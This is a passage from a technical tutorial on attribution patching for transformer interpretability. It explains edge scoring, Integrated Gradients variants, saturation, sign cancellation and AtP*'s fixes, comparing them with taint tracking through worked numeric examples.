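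Both versions need a contrasting prompt. Researchers can easily write one for a test sentence, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this becomes much harder for natural text and for behavior that takes several steps. One answer is to go back to a baseline of zero, which needs no second prompt. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. To trace how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, they used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". They multiplied each MLP neuron's change in activation by a slope taken from a version of the model with linear replacements for its nonlinear steps. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for the right verb almost completely. Without pairs, they multiplied the slope by the activation itself, which is gradient times input applied to a neuron.

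### What it costs

Attribution patching needs a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on one of them, which together take about as much computation as four forward passes. The multiplications at the end add a negligible amount.

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so activation patching needs 120,000 runs to cover every head at every position in a 100-token prompt. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. The gap grows with the number of components. For the 1,024-token prompt on Chinchilla mentioned earlier, activation patching would take 2.7 billion forward passes to cover every neuron, while attribution patching would still take the equivalent of about four. Checking the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons with activation patching would bring the total for attribution patching to roughly 1,004.

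Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible researcher would not patch everything separately. One could patch each head at all positions together, then patch positions separately only for the heads that matter. Kramár and colleagues tested several such strategies. In one, they patched fixed blocks of components and then searched the blocks with large effects. In another, they patched random subsets and compared the average effects of subsets with and without a given component. They ran these on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted all the computation needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching did better than any of the alternatives.

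These amounts of compute are for one pair of prompts and grow in proportion to the number of pairs. To score a component over many pairs, Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. Otherwise, a component that raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others could score near zero.

### Scoring the connections between components

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) score the *edges* between components, a method they call *edge attribution patching*. An edge is the route by which one component's output enters another's input. They score edges because a list of important components does not show how those components work together. Two heads may both matter without either using the other's output.

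Patching the edge from an early head $u$ to a later head $v$ means that $v$ receives $u$'s output from the contrasting prompt while every other component still receives the clean one. The estimated effect is

$$\hat{\Delta}_{u \to v} = \big(a_u(x') - a_u(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

where $\text{in}_v$ is the input that $v$ reads from the residual stream.

One ordinary backward pass computes the slopes needed for every edge, because the residual stream is a sum. The input to $v$ is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the earlier components, and a small change in the sum has the same effect whichever term it came from. The slope at the input to $v$ therefore applies to every edge that ends there. According to *Beyond Patching*, even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges, and activation patching would need a forward pass for each.

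The sign of a score shows whether corrupting an edge raises or lowers the logit difference. In the task with John and Mary, GPT-2 Small has heads that copy the right name to the output and other heads that oppose it. Syed and colleagues found mostly negative scores on the edges leaving the copying heads, because corrupting these edges lowers the logit difference, and mostly positive scores on the edges leaving the opposing heads. A taint label would be the same on both groups of edges. TaintCheck's linked records also describe connections between operations, but they don't include a sign or a size.

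Syed and colleagues rank the edges by absolute score and keep the highest to obtain a *circuit*, a small part of the network that accounts for a behavior. They compared the results with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand for three tasks. Edge attribution patching recovered these circuits better than ACDC on two of the tasks, and ACDC did better on the third. This is surprising because ACDC uses activation patching to remove edges that make little difference, while edge attribution patching only approximates activation patching, and many of its individual scores were far from the true effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-derived circuits are imperfect references. They recommend running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved the results on the one task where they tried it.

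Attribution patching fails with one popular metric, *KL divergence*, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities have moved from the clean ones. KL divergence is never negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum on the clean run, where its gradient is zero. Every edge therefore gets a score of zero, including edges the model needs. Syed and colleagues used metrics such as the logit difference instead.

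### Labels as a simplified derivative

Engineers who optimize designs by computer have run into the same problem with zero slopes, and some solve it with what is essentially taint tracking.

The *Jacobian* is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Most of its entries may be zero, and knowing which ones makes it less work to compute. If two inputs never affect the same output, an engineer can vary both in a single run and still tell which input caused each change. *NaN-Propagation* (Sharpe, 2025) gives the example of a model that calculates the weight of an aircraft wing from 38 inputs. Because some of the inputs share no outputs, 25 runs are enough instead of 38.

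The usual way to find the zeros of a Jacobian is to compute it once, at a typical input, and assume that any entry that is zero there is zero everywhere. This gives the wrong answer for $x^2$ at $x = 0$, where the derivative is zero although it is nonzero at every other input. Sharpe points out that such errors are more common than one would expect, because engineers like to start from a design that is already near the best one, and slopes are close to zero near an optimum.

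Hill and Dalle find the possible nonzero entries by attaching a set of input indices to each number in the computation. The input $x_j$ starts with the set $\{j\}$. Suppose the program then combines two numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ into $\gamma = \varphi(\alpha, \beta)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\gamma = \partial_1\varphi\,\nabla\alpha + \partial_2\varphi\,\nabla\beta$$

where $\partial_1\varphi$ and $\partial_2\varphi$ are the slopes of the operation with respect to its two operands. Now replace every nonzero number by 1 and addition by OR. With $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ standing for that replacement, the result is

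$$\mathbf{1}[\nabla\gamma] \le \mathbf{1}[\partial_1\varphi]\,\mathbf{1}[\nabla\alpha] \ \lor\ \mathbf{1}[\partial_2\varphi]\,\mathbf{1}[\nabla\beta]$$

For addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, Hill and Dalle set both operation bits to 1, so $\gamma$ receives the union of the two sets. Dytan uses the same rule for its taint labels, which are in this sense derivatives without size or sign.

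The relation is an inequality because the sets no longer contain the numbers that might have cancelled. In $x - x$, the two slopes are 1 and −1 and add up to 0, but the OR of two ones is 1. Hill and Dalle accept such overestimates because they slow the program somewhat but leave the derivatives correct. If an index were missing, the program could vary two inputs together even though they share an output, and it would then compute wrong slopes without warning. Hill and Dalle therefore prefer over-tainting to under-tainting, as designers of attack detectors usually do.

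The correspondence fails for operations like rounding. A rounded number depends on its input, so a taint tracker would normally label it. But rounding has zero slope almost everywhere, so Hill and Dalle drop the index.

They also distinguish two kinds of pattern. A *global* pattern contains every input that could have a nonzero slope for some input values, while a *local* pattern applies only to the current values. For $\max(\alpha, \beta)$, the global rule keeps both sets and the local rule keeps only the set of the larger number. For the earlier function $y = \max(0, x - 10)$ at $x = 3$, the global pattern includes $x$ and the local pattern is empty. The local pattern is more precise but has to be recomputed for each new input, whereas a global pattern can be reused. The global version carries no values, so it lacks the information to determine which branch a program would take, and Hill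 and Dalle's software stops with an error at an ordinary `if` statement.

Dynamic taint tracking is partly local and partly global. It uses local information when it follows the branches that the actual run takes, but at most operations it applies the global rule and ignores the values. A transformer has no branches, so only the global part is left.

### Four inputs compared

One small function is enough to show how labels, slopes and true effects come apart:

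$$y = x_1 x_2 + (x_3 - x_3) + \sigma(x_4)$$

The *sigmoid* function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The inputs start at (0, 5, 1, 8), and we change them one at a time to 1, 7, 2 and −8. The linear estimate is the slope at the starting point multiplied by the change, as in attribution patching.

| Input | Change | Taint label on $y$ | Slope | Linear estimate | True effect |
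|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | 5 to 7 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 to 2 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 8 to −8 | yes | 0.0003 | −0.005 | −0.999 |

Plain taint tracking labels $y$ with all four inputs. The output $y$ does depend on three of them, but not on $x_3$, so that label is over-tainting. The backward pass correctly gives $x_3$ a gradient of zero, because it adds slopes of 1 and −1. It badly underestimates the effect of changing $x_4$, because the sigmoid is almost flat at 8, but the change to −8 crosses its entire steep part.

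The label from $x_2$ is harder to judge. While $x_1$ is 0, the estimated and true effects of changing $x_2$ are both 0. Once $x_1$ is 1, raising $x_2$ from 5 to 7 adds 2 to $y$. The label records this possible effect, which activation patching misses when it changes one value at a time. Changing both inputs together raises $y$ by 7, although their separate effects add up to only 5.

Patching in the reverse direction detects the influence of $x_2$. If we start from (1, 7, 2, −8) and restore only $x_2$ to 5, the slope with respect to $x_2$ is now 1, so the estimate is −2, which is also the true effect.

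Hill and Dalle's local pattern would keep all four indices. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is zero at this point, but their rules keep both operands of a multiplication or subtraction, even for local patterns. To do better, the tracer would have to use the values it multiplies and track how $x_3$ enters twice.

Sharpe's method gives the same four labels without a tracker. It uses NaN ("not a number"), a special value that turns the result of almost any arithmetic into NaN. Sharpe sets one input at a time to NaN, runs the program and checks which outputs have become NaN. The method flags $x_2$ because zero times NaN is NaN, and $x_3$ because NaN minus NaN is NaN. On the wing model, it found dozens of dependencies that the slope-based method had missed. Sharpe accepts the false positives for the same reason as Hill and Dalle.

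If we take the true effects in the table as the reference and ignore estimates smaller than 0.01, the labels have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while the linear estimates have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Both get an F1 score of about 0.67, although they make opposite mistakes. The tie results from the chosen inputs, but it is a reason to look at the errors themselves before comparing F1 scores.

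### Why yes-or-no labels fill a transformer

If every token in a prompt has its own taint label, the output of the first attention layer at position $t$ carries the labels of all tokens up to and including $t$. This happens because every softmax weight is positive and a yes-or-no rule ignores its size. If one score is 10 below another, its weight is only about 0.00005, but the rule treats it the same as a weight of 0.9.

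After that one layer, the tracker has no new labels to add. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the last position has all 1,024 labels, and later layers only pass them on. Across all positions, the tracker has assigned 524,800 labels. It would assign the same ones to any other prompt of that length, so it could compute them without reading the text or loading the model's weights. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call this "taint explosion" in *GIF* and argue for measuring the amount of influence instead.

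Labelling components instead of tokens helps very little, because a head in an early layer has a route to nearly everything computed after it at the same position or a later one. The labels would rule out only components with no route to the prediction, such as neurons in the last layer at positions before the final one. An analyst could identify these from a diagram of the architecture.

Some transformers have *sliding-window* layers, in which each position attends only to a fixed number of recent positions, and the attention weights outside that window are exactly zero for any text. A global pattern can safely drop the labels from positions outside the window. This helps less as the number of layers grows, because each layer passes on what the previous one collected. With windows of 100 tokens, including the current one, information can travel 99 positions per layer. After ten such layers,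 the last position of a 1,024-token prompt carries the labels of all but the first 33 tokens, and a single layer of ordinary attention could add those too.

Another way to obtain zeros is to replace the softmax. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) uses *entmax*, a family of functions that give exactly zero weight to positions with low scores. In one member of the family, the weight of position $i$ is $\max(0, s_i - \tau)$, where $s_i$ is its score and the threshold $\tau$ is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. With scores of 0 and −10, the weights are 1 and 0, so the second position contributes nothing.

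The second position's zero weight depends on the text. If a different token at that position raised its score to −0.5, the weights would become 0.75 and 0.25. The position therefore influences the output even when its weight is zero, much as an untaken branch does in a program. A local pattern would drop the position's label at that point, but a tracker meant to catch every dependence has to keep it. Labels then accumulate under entmax just as they do under softmax.

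With an ordinary softmax, one could instead ignore weights below some cut-off. Duarte and colleagues prove that if the dropped weights in a single head add up to $\epsilon$ and no value vector is longer than $B$, removing those positions and rescaling the remaining weights changes the average of the values by at most $2B\epsilon$. The proof does not cover replacement, where the new token may have a key that matches the query far better and attracts a large weight. Xu and colleagues avoid the cut-off by keeping the attention weights and using them to bound how much influence can pass along each route.

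## Saturation: when the slope is flat but the influence is real

The softmax gives every position a weight above zero, which is why taint labels spread through a transformer quickly. Gradients through the softmax can instead miss real influence. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change to a query or key barely moves the weights, so the slopes are close to zero even if a larger change would send the head's attention somewhere else. Kramár and colleagues identified this saturation as one of two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching.

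### Attention over two keys

Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{s_1}$ turns the first weight into a sigmoid of the difference between the scores:

$$a_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}} = \sigma(d), \qquad d = s_1 - s_2$$

The slope of this curve is $a_1(1-a_1)$. At $d = 8$ the weight $a_1$ is 0.9997, and if patching a key moves $d$ to −8, the head switches to the other position. The slope at $d = 8$ is 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the change in weight is −0.005, while the true change is −0.999. These are the same numbers as for $x_4$ in the earlier table.

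Suppose that reading from the first position instead of the second adds 3 to the metric. The true effect of the patch is then about −3, but attribution patching estimates −0.016.

Real prompts have more than two positions, but the same curve appears when only one key changes. If $Z$ is the sum of the exponentiated scores at all the other positions, the weight of position $i$ is $\sigma(s_i - \ln Z)$. A new query changes all the scores, so the curve is more complicated, but it is still flat wherever one score is well above the rest.

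Patching in the reverse direction revealed the influence of $x_2$ in the earlier example, but it does not help here because the slope at −8 is also 0.0003.

Taint tracking avoids this false negative because a taint label passes through this softmax whatever the weights are. But the label would be the same for a patch that moved $d$ from 8 to 6, which changes the weight by only 0.002.

### Confident predictions

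The final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, can saturate too. Let $z_j$ be the logit of token $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. The log-probability of a token $y$ is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term has slope 1 with respect to $z_y$, and the second subtracts $e^{z_y}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $p_y$ itself. So

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_j} = -p_j \ \text{ for every other token } j$$

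As the model becomes certain of $y$, all of these slopes approach zero. The backward pass starts from them, so every score in the network shrinks. With a vocabulary of two tokens, we can compare three metrics when the logit difference moves from 8 to −8:

| Metric | Slope at 8 | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit difference | 1 | −16 | −16 |
| log-probability of the first token | 0.0003 | −0.005 | −8.000 |
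| probability of the first token | 0.0003 | −0.005 | −0.999 |

For the log-probability, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 1,500.

This does less harm to a ranking than a saturated attention head does. Taking out the common factor gives

$$\nabla \log p_y = (1-p_y)\,\nabla\Big(z_y - \sum_{j \ne y} w_j z_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}$$

where the $w_j$ stay fixed at their current values. Every component's score on a given prompt contains the same factor $1 - p_y$, so the factor cannot change their order. It does matter when a researcher averages over prompts. A prompt on which the model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 has a factor of 0.5, and one with a probability of 0.999 has a factor of 0.001, so the confident prompt counts for almost nothing. The factor also defeats any fixed cut-off, and it explains how an output can reflect part of a prompt while showing hardly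 any sensitivity to small perturbations.

Using the logit difference as the metric removes this factor, but Kramár and colleagues used the log-probability in their main experiments. They thought the logit difference might favor attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits. It also requires choosing a particular wrong answer, which is awkward when a prompt has several plausible continuations. Neither metric affects saturation in the attention heads.

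### Averaging the slope along a path

The best-known fix comes from research on image classifiers and other networks that predates the current language models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Moving from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. The paper's method, *Integrated Gradients*, averages the gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. The gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1, equal to the change in output.

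For a function of several inputs, with input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual ones. The chain rule gives the rate at which the output changes along the way:

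$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Adding up this rate over the whole path shows that the scores sum to the total change, $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness*. If only one input differs from the baseline and the output differs too, that input's score is the whole change, even if the function is flat at the end of the path.

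When several inputs change, scores that satisfy completeness can still differ from the effect of changing each input alone. For the product $x_1x_2$ in the earlier example, the separate effects were 5 and 0, but the joint effect was 7. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 6 and $x_2$ a score of 1, splitting the extra 2 equally between them.

Integrated gradients can also miss an input altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path, it gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. But resetting either one to 0 would lower the output by 1, so activation patching would find both. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, gives each a score of ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

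The user must choose the baseline, and the scores account only for the difference from it. In the first example, a baseline of 1 instead of 0 would give $x$ a score of 0, because the function has the same value at 1 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. For circuits, the contrasting prompt is usually the baseline, so a token that is the same in both prompts gets no score.

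The other choice is the number of points at which to measure the slope, since a computer can only approximate the integral. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass. For the attention weight that falls by 0.999, evenly spaced points that include $d = 8$ but leave out $d = -8$ give these estimates:

| Points on the path | Estimated change in weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.005 |
| 2 | −2.003 |
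| 3 | −0.650 |
| 5 | −0.947 |
| 10 | −0.999 |

Using one point is the same as ordinary attribution patching. With two points, the second falls exactly on the steepest part of the curve, and the estimate is twice the true change. Sundararajan and colleagues used between 20 and 300 points.

### Integrated Gradients for circuits

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines Integrated Gradients with edge attribution patching in a method called EAP-IG. Words such as "key" and "keys" can't be blended, so EAP-IG blends their token vectors. It runs the model on several blends of the clean and contrasting prompts, averages each edge's slope across the runs, and multiplies that average by the change in activation. Each blend needs one backward pass to cover all the edges, so with five blends the method takes about five times as long as edge attribution patching.

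The blends also solve the problem with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the clean run. On a partly blended prompt, the model's output differs from its output on the clean run, so the gradient is generally nonzero.

Completeness does not hold for EAP-IG's edge scores. The token vectors move in a straight line, but the activations computed from them generally do not. On a curved path, each slope should be weighted by how fast the activation is moving at that point, but EAP-IG weights all slopes equally. The blended inputs also change every component at once, while activation patching changes one component directly and the others change only as a result.

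Hanna and colleagues judged the circuits by *faithfulness*. They replaced the activations on all edges outside the circuit with those from the contrasting prompt and measured how much of the original behavior remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M(x')}{M(x) - M(x')}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model does on the contrasting prompt. The tests covered six tasks on GPT-2 Small, which has 32,491 edges. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from edge attribution patching. One of the older method's largest failures was on subject–verb agreement, where its circuits had a faithfulness of zero until they contained about 1,000 edges. It had given too low a score to an edge that the task needs, the one from the token vectors to the first MLP.

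This result also weakens the earlier evidence for edge attribution patching, which was based on overlap with circuits that researchers had found by hand. On the task with John and Mary, the smallest edge attribution patching circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-derived circuit's components had a faithfulness of zero.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors in estimating the true effects were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores did correlate better with the true effects, and its ranking was better for roughly the top 50 edges but worse over all edges. A few badly underestimated edges can ruin a circuit, so fixing those may matter more than reducing the average error.

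Hanna and colleagues also tried a simpler method that averages the slopes on the clean and contrasting prompts, without any blends. EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. This average would be useless for the softmax that goes from 8 to −8, because the curve is flat at both ends. Its good results suggest that most of the important saturation in these tasks occurred on only one of the two prompts. On the John and Mary task, however, when the metric was the logit difference, the circuits found by edge attribution patching and EAP-IG did not get much above a faithfulness of 0.6, while circuits built from true effects quickly passed 0.8.

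Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, traced part of this gap to the straight path. For one edge in the John and Mary task, the slope was close to zero along the first and last fifths of the path, so several of EAP-IG's five points told it little. Their method chooses the path as it goes. At each step, it changes the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to the output with the contrasting activation. With 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 Small, the results were:

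| Method | Faithfulness, John and Mary | Faithfulness, comparing years | Time for John and Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 233 seconds |

A flat stretch of the path does not distort an exact integral, because the output hardly changes there and the stretch adds almost nothing to the score. It is a problem only when the integral is approximated with a few points, because some of them are wasted on the flat stretch. A fair test would therefore also give EAP-IG enough extra points to match EAP-GP's running time. EAP-GP also moves further from the theory behind Integrated Gradients. It leaves out the speed of the activation along its curved path, and its rule for choosing steps does not guarantee that the path ends at the contrasting activation, so its scores need not add up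 to the full change in output. Zhang and colleagues found that using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, which they attribute partly to unstable gradient directions near the end of the path.

### How much the circuits vary

A circuit can be faithful on the prompts used to find it and still depend heavily on the choice of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. From each set of prompt pairs, they drew 100 new sets at random with replacement, so some pairs appeared several times and others not at all. They found a circuit for each new set and compared the circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 25 edges that share 18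 have an index of 18/32, or 0.56.

That was also the average across models and tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the index was 1.00 for subject–verb agreement and 0.67 for the John and Mary task, but in the two Llama models it was only 0.39 and 0.34 for the John and Mary task. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of their eight combinations of model and task reached it. Fresh prompts from the same generator gave a higher average of 0.79. Random redrawing is a harsher test because it leaves out about a third of the pairs each time.

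Some of this variation is real, because an edge's importance differs between prompts. For GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues also measured the true effect of every edge on each prompt pair, and the standard deviation across pairs was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Better estimates could remove only the additional variation.

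The settings sometimes mattered even more than the prompts. On the task of comparing years, the researchers changed how EAP-IG combined scores across prompts and where it took its replacement activations from, and the two resulting circuits for one version of Llama had a Jaccard index of only 0.086. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so there was no reason to prefer one based on faithfulness. The instability on the John and Mary task is harder to interpret because the Llama circuits there disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of prompts, so they were poor explanations to begin with.

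Later work suggests that circuits vary with the analyst's choices but are not arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied these choices for one model and one task and found an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns circuit discovery on many random subsets of the data and includes a component only if it appears often enough. Over 40 repetitions on each of 100 image classes, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.97. The method removes most of the variation caused by borderline components, but an edge that saturation hides in every subset would still be missing from every circuit.

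### Recomputing the softmax

In the same month as EAP-IG, Kramár and colleagues published AtP\*, an improved version of attribution patching that includes a fix specifically for queries and keys. Because the softmax is a simple formula, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use a linear estimate only for what comes after them.

For a query, this means combining the query from the contrasting prompt with the keys from the clean prompt and applying the softmax to get patched weights $a_i^{\text{patch}}$. The estimate is then

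$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{query}} = \sum_i \big(a_i^{\text{patch}} - a_i\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

In the two-key example, suppose the slope of the metric is 3 with respect to the first weight and 0 with respect to the second. The first weight changes by −0.999, so the estimate is now −3.00. The earlier estimate was −0.016 because it used the flat slope of the softmax.

Keys are harder, because one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing the full softmax for each pair of key and query would take operations proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that changing one score leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a new key raises the first to 0.8. The other two must share the remaining 0.2 in the ratio 3 to 2, so they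 become 0.12 and 0.08. One number per pair of key and query is therefore enough, and the computation grows only with the square of the length. Correcting all the queries and keys in the model takes less computation than two forward passes.

The same idea applies to neurons. If a neuron computes $\max(0, u)$ and its input $u$ goes from −2 to 3, the slope with respect to $u$ is 0 on the clean prompt, so the estimate is 0 too. But the neuron's output goes from 0 to 3, and multiplying that change by the slope with respect to the output avoids the flat region. Kramár and colleagues therefore score each neuron by its output.

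Kramár and colleagues tested the query-key fix on Pythia-12B. The clean prompt gave the city as Barcelona and asked for the country, and the contrasting prompt used Beijing. They patched the queries, keys, values and outputs of the attention heads at every position, then compared the rankings by true and estimated effect. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many influential queries and keys far too low. Patching many of these caused a large change in some attention weight, as expected if saturation was the cause. With the fix, far fewer important components were ranked too low, and it accounted for most of AtP\*'s improvement on this prompt pair. They also recommend the fix for attention components when averaging over many prompts.

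The fix covers only the softmax that a query or key feeds into directly. If a head in layer 3 influences a query in layer 9, and the softmax in layer 9 is saturated, the estimate for the early head still depends on that softmax's flat slope. Zhang and Wang found in 2026 that most of the error in attribution patching comes from parts of the network after the patched component, and that the curvature at the patched component hardly predicts the error.

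Integrated Gradients can handle the later layers if it follows a separate path for each component, moving that component alone from its clean activation to its contrasting one. By completeness, the exact integral then equals the component's true effect. Zhang and Wang tried this with ten points on each head's path. They measured the error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, on the five heads with the largest true effects. In GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, the error fell from 18.1% to 3.3%. In Pythia-410M on factual questions, it fell only from 68.7% to 63.9%, which is surprising because the exact integral would have no error.

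Separate paths also remove the main advantage of attribution patching, since each head now needs its own backward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points per head would take about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters, and they propose a second-order correction that needs less compute instead. Activation patching needs only one forward pass per head on each prompt pair, so at this level of detail it is exact and uses less compute than ten-point Integrated Gradients.

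## Sign cancellation: when opposite contributions hide each other

A score can be close to zero even when no slope along the way is flat. The chain rule adds up the contributions from every route between a component and the metric, and large positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues found this to be the other common cause of false negatives in attribution patching. Sometimes, though, the near-zero score is correct and the taint label is wrong.

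### When zero is the right answer

For $y = x - x$, the gradient is correctly zero, and a taint label on $y$ is over-tainting. Backpropagation needs no special rule for this. It also correctly gives a zero gradient for `b := a + 1` followed by `c := b - a`, which TaintCheck labels wrongly.

The same cancellation can happen in a transformer when a later layer adds the negative of what an earlier layer wrote. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this *erasure* and illustrate it with a toy model, $y = x + f(x)$. If $f(x) = -x$, the output is 0 for every input. Erasure was only partial in the language model they studied, and the estimates become fragile when erasure is partial.

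### Direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel

What a component writes to the residual stream can have a *direct effect* on the logits through the final matrix. It can also have an *indirect effect* when later layers read it and change their own outputs in response.

Suppose that patching a neuron has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, so its true effect is 0.05. The direct route is nearly linear, and attribution patching estimates it well. The indirect route passes through further softmaxes and neurons, so its estimate is likely to be somewhat off:

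| Estimate of the indirect effect | Value | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| exact | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 5% too large | −0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 5% too small | −0.9025 | 0.0975 |
| 10% too large | −1.045 | −0.045 |

Overestimating one part by 5% makes the total twenty times too small. If both effects had been positive, the total would have been 1.95, and the same error would have changed it by only 2.4%. The absolute error is 0.0475 in both cases, but cancellation makes the total much smaller. For this reason, Zhang and Wang use absolute rather than relative error bounds when an estimate is near zero.

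With a score of 0.0025, the neuron ranks far below others whose true effect is 0.05, probably too low for anyone to check it.

### Dropping one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, *GradDrop*, is the other half of AtP\*, alongside the query-key fix. It interrupts the cancellation by blocking some of the routes:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
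2. Choose a layer and run a backward pass, but set the gradient through that layer's additions to the residual stream to zero. The gradient can still pass the layer along the stream itself.
3. Multiply each component's new slope by its change in activation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, then average the absolute values of each component's scores.

Blocking a layer's gradient amounts to holding that layer's output at its clean value. If $\hat{\Delta}_c^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate for component $c$ with layer $\ell$ blocked, and the model has $L$ layers, the final score is

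$$\text{GradDrop}_c = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{\Delta}_c^{(\ell)}\big|$$

The sum has $L$ terms, but blocking the component's own layer always gives 0, so Kramár and colleagues divide by $L-1$.

Suppose our neuron is in the first layer of a five-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through layer 3. With the 5% overestimate, the scores are:

| Blocked layer | Estimate |
|---|---|
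| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.0025 |

They add up to 1.0075, and dividing by 4 gives 0.25, about a hundred times the original score and five times the true effect. In a model with 36 layers, the same neuron would score 0.03, which is too low. GradDrop is therefore useful for ranking components but not for estimating the size of their effects.

GradDrop can also produce false positives. If the direct and indirect effects were +1 and −1, the true effect would be 0, but GradDrop would still give the neuron a score of 0.25 in the five-layer model. A taint tracker produces the same kind of false positive on $x - x$, though here activation patching would expose it.

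They tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B with the Barcelona and Beijing prompt pair. It greatly improved the ranking of the neurons that attribution patching had underrated most. To check whether cancellation was responsible, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its true effect. In the example above, this ratio is 20. For three of the recovered neurons, it was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. In the first two, the direct effect was much larger than the true effect, so the indirect effect must have opposed it. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect routes, which the ratio doesn't measure. Cancellation is a plausible explanation, but three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence for it.

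GradDrop takes one extra backward pass per layer. The gradient is unchanged between the output and the blocked layer, so reusing that part reduces the total for $L$ layers to $(L+1)/2$ backward passes. For 36 layers this is 18.5 backward passes, or about as much computation as 37 forward passes. Ordinary attribution patching takes as much as four forward passes in total.

GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because a near-perfect cancellation on one prompt pair often disappears on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for single pairs. They also leave it out when scoring edges, because scoring the edges leaving a component already separates its positive and negative contributions.

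### Opposite effects on different prompts

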